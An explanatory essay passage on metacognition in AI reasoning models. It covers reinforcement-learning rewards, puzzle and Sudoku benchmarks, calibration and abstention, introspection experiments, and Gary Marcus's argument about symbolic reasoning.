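In the simplest case, the reward r_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A_i determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an A_i of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

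DeepSeek's program graded only the answer, not the reasoning. If the model writes "wait, that can't be right", returns to an earlier step and then gets the correct answer, the training makes the whole sequence more likely, including the return. Checking and backtracking become more common because they help the model reach correct answers. Both already appeared in the human-written text the model had learned from, so the training could build on them.

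DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more. R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored 79.8 per cent. OpenAI disclosed much less about its method but reported a similar gain on the same contest, from 12 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for o1.

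o1 scored 93 per cent when OpenAI had it attempt each problem a thousand times and used a separately trained scoring function to choose among the answers. This partly solved Altman's problem of picking out the one good answer among thousands.

### Planning and checking

A model can plan over a long task only if it keeps its plan. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that a model must work out by playing. It then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed it when it grew long. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had completed more than the first level under the official set-up, but with the new settings Sol completed all six. The model could evidently plan much better than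 its first score suggested, though it needed the right software around it.

The best evidence on whether models check their own work comes from logic puzzles, where a program can test every move. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) gave 51 models 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33 per cent with no reasoning and 27 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Waugh then let the model make moves one at a time and ask a tool which rules it had broken. On the 84 puzzles it tried both ways, its success rate rose from about 20 to 56 per cent. The tool only applied the puzzle's rules, which a careful solver could do unaided, so a model that checked its own work thoroughly would have gained much less.

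### Sudoku in text and in code

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sudoku, the example Gates used. It contains 100 puzzles, most with unusual extra rules, and models had to solve each in a single response without tools. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved.

| Model | Reasoning model? | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
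| GPT-4.1 | No | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 60.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 73.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Results on the smallest grids support Gates's diagnosis, since models that wrote out their reasoning at length did far better on them. The same models nearly always failed on full-size grids. Sakana AI (2025), the Tokyo company behind the benchmark, found that they often committed to a path that looked valid until a contradiction appeared near the end. In many cases the model then concluded that the puzzle had no solution, instead of tracing the contradiction to its own earlier guess.

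Later models do better. By March 2026, GPT-5 at high effort led on the 9×9 puzzles with 25.7 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks. On the ordinary Sudokus in Waugh's collection, GPT-5.2 had the best single-answer result, 20 per cent. With the checking tool it reached 33.3 per cent, but that seems to mean one puzzle out of three. Several successors to these models have since come out, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do.

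Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026) reported lower scores in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, where three models from 2025 solved between 0 and 4 per cent of 100 handmade Sudokus with standard rules. These scores need more caution because the researchers limited most runs to 8,192 tokens, which may have stopped some models before they could finish. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 31,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku of normal difficulty, according to *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). The limit does not fully explain the low scores, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved only 2 per cent without it.

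The same researchers tested a small neural network that other developers had trained only on Sudoku, and it solved 98 per cent of the puzzles. The network repeatedly updates an internal representation of the whole grid instead of writing tokens, and it needed about three rounds on average for the puzzles it solved. It avoids the weakness Gates described because it never has to commit to the top-left digit first, but it can't do anything except Sudoku.

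All these results change if the model is allowed to write and run code. A short program can solve any standard Sudoku by trying a digit, moving to the next empty cell and going back whenever it hits a conflict. This counts as success by Gates's criteria, since his list included choosing an external tool, but it is little evidence of how well the model reasons in text.

The two abilities are also hard to separate, because a model told to write a solver may work out the answer first and put it into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) proposes detecting this by comparing the model's working with its program and labelling how much of the answer the program takes from that working.

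### Effort, tools and the Riemann hypothesis

Reasoning models vary their effort by writing more tokens when a problem is hard. Kimi K2 Thinking used about 2,300 tokens on trivial Sudokus and 56,000 on hard ones.

It is less clear that the model judges how much effort a problem deserves. On the hard examples of another puzzle, Light Up, Kimi averaged exactly 65,536 tokens and solved none. That number is a power of two and almost certainly the output limit, so every attempt must have run until it was cut off. A stuck person would probably have given up or tried something else. Users also make part of the decision, and GPT-5.2's large gain on Waugh's puzzles came from a setting he turned up.

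*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that models are poor at dividing limited effort among several problems, estimating whether more work will help, and deciding when to move on. The survey describes a similar weakness with tools. Researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, and the classifier's output improved decisions about when to use a tool. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model therefore had some of the information about its own competence that monitoring requires, but did not use it for control.

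The most striking example of effort is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Gates had used as his example when he spoke to Altman. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

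The proof shows that a model can put an enormous amount of work to good use. It is weaker evidence that a model can decide for itself where to direct that work. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. By his own account he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and moving to another that might let him combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Lean did much of the checking, so nobody has to rely on Claude's confidence in the result.

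### A sense of confidence

Current models fall furthest short of Gates's list on confidence. Good calibration isn't enough, because a well-calibrated model may still state the same confidence for every answer, which doesn't help identify the mistakes. The model also needs to be more confident about right answers than wrong ones, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues report that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate and that they are mostly overconfident, though results vary by task. In one study they cover, leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but reasoning models were no better at this than other models. In another, long reasoning made answers more accurate but the model's assessment of them worse. So the training that improved models' checking does not seem to have improved their judgment of how confident to be.

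Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), offered an explanation. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, even if it has a 5 per cent chance of being right. They proposed taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs three points, a model that is right with probability p expects to score

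```
p − 3(1 − p)
```

which is above zero only when p is more than 0.75. Below that, it does better to abstain. The same argument applies to reasoning training whenever the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as in the simple case above.

When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 with reasoning got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. If the newer model had abstained at random, it would have lost about half its correct answers. It got only slightly fewer right than o4-mini, so it must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Doing that requires a useful signal of doubt and a tendency to act on it.

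Liu and colleagues describe work, some of it their own, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for judging their performance accurately as well as for performing well. The uncertainty the models expressed then matched their internal uncertainty more closely. Without such training, leading models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty accurately, even with specially written prompts.

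### Metacognition or an imitation of it?

A model that writes "I'm not sure about this" may only be repeating what people write about similar questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem by testing models' behavior, as psychologists do with animals, and ignoring what models say about themselves.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded how each model did on the questions, and he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as subject and length. Many models delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation between delegating a question and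 having got it wrong never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member. The other models often relied on misleading cues. Several handed off questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Most OpenAI models were also reluctant to delegate, which is a failure of control and could hide decent monitoring.

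His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer. If it can work out what it said, it should give a different answer. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have.

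*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether a model can monitor its own internal activity. His team recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in Claude, then added that pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some cases it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

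These experiments suggest that models have some real but weak and unreliable access to their internal states. The newest model Ackerman tested dates from August 2025, and he ran most of the models without extended reasoning, so his results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The difference between real monitoring and imitation matters even if one cares only about behaviour, as Gates did, because a model that judges difficulty by how a question looks will be confident about the wrong questions whenever appearances mislead.

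### Marcus and explicit symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the belief that scaling is enough, welcomed Gates's remarks in 2024 as "a huge breath of fresh air". He asked why anyone should wait to work on metacognition when two more rounds of scaling would probably cost over $100 billion. He also doubted that metacognition could work without explicit symbols, the basis of classical AI, because he did not see how a system could reflect at a high level on "uninterpretable black boxes".

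The first comment is based on a misunderstanding, because Gates expected work on scaling and metacognition to happen at the same time. Marcus also worried that nobody would work on metacognition while the money went to scaling, but o1 appeared within three months.

R1-Zero is good evidence against his second comment. DeepSeek gave it no symbolic reasoning component, and it learned to check its steps and abandon bad ones through rewards for correct answers. Its written working is made of symbols, but Marcus meant the symbols of classical AI, which a program manipulates by fixed rules, and no such program produced that working. A rule-based program did mark R1-Zero's answers during training, but that is a much smaller role than the one Marcus had in mind.

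In July 2025, Marcus argued that newer systems had accidentally vindicated him. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could write and run code, and he counted the combination as partly symbolic because a code interpreter is a symbolic system. That fairly describes how many of the best systems now work. Waugh's rule checker and Lean are also symbolic, and both checked work more reliably than the model could alone. But the 2025 argument is weaker than Marcus's 2024 claim that metacognition needs symbols to operate on. These cases show that a model that already plans and checks to some extent becomes more reliable with symbolic tools.
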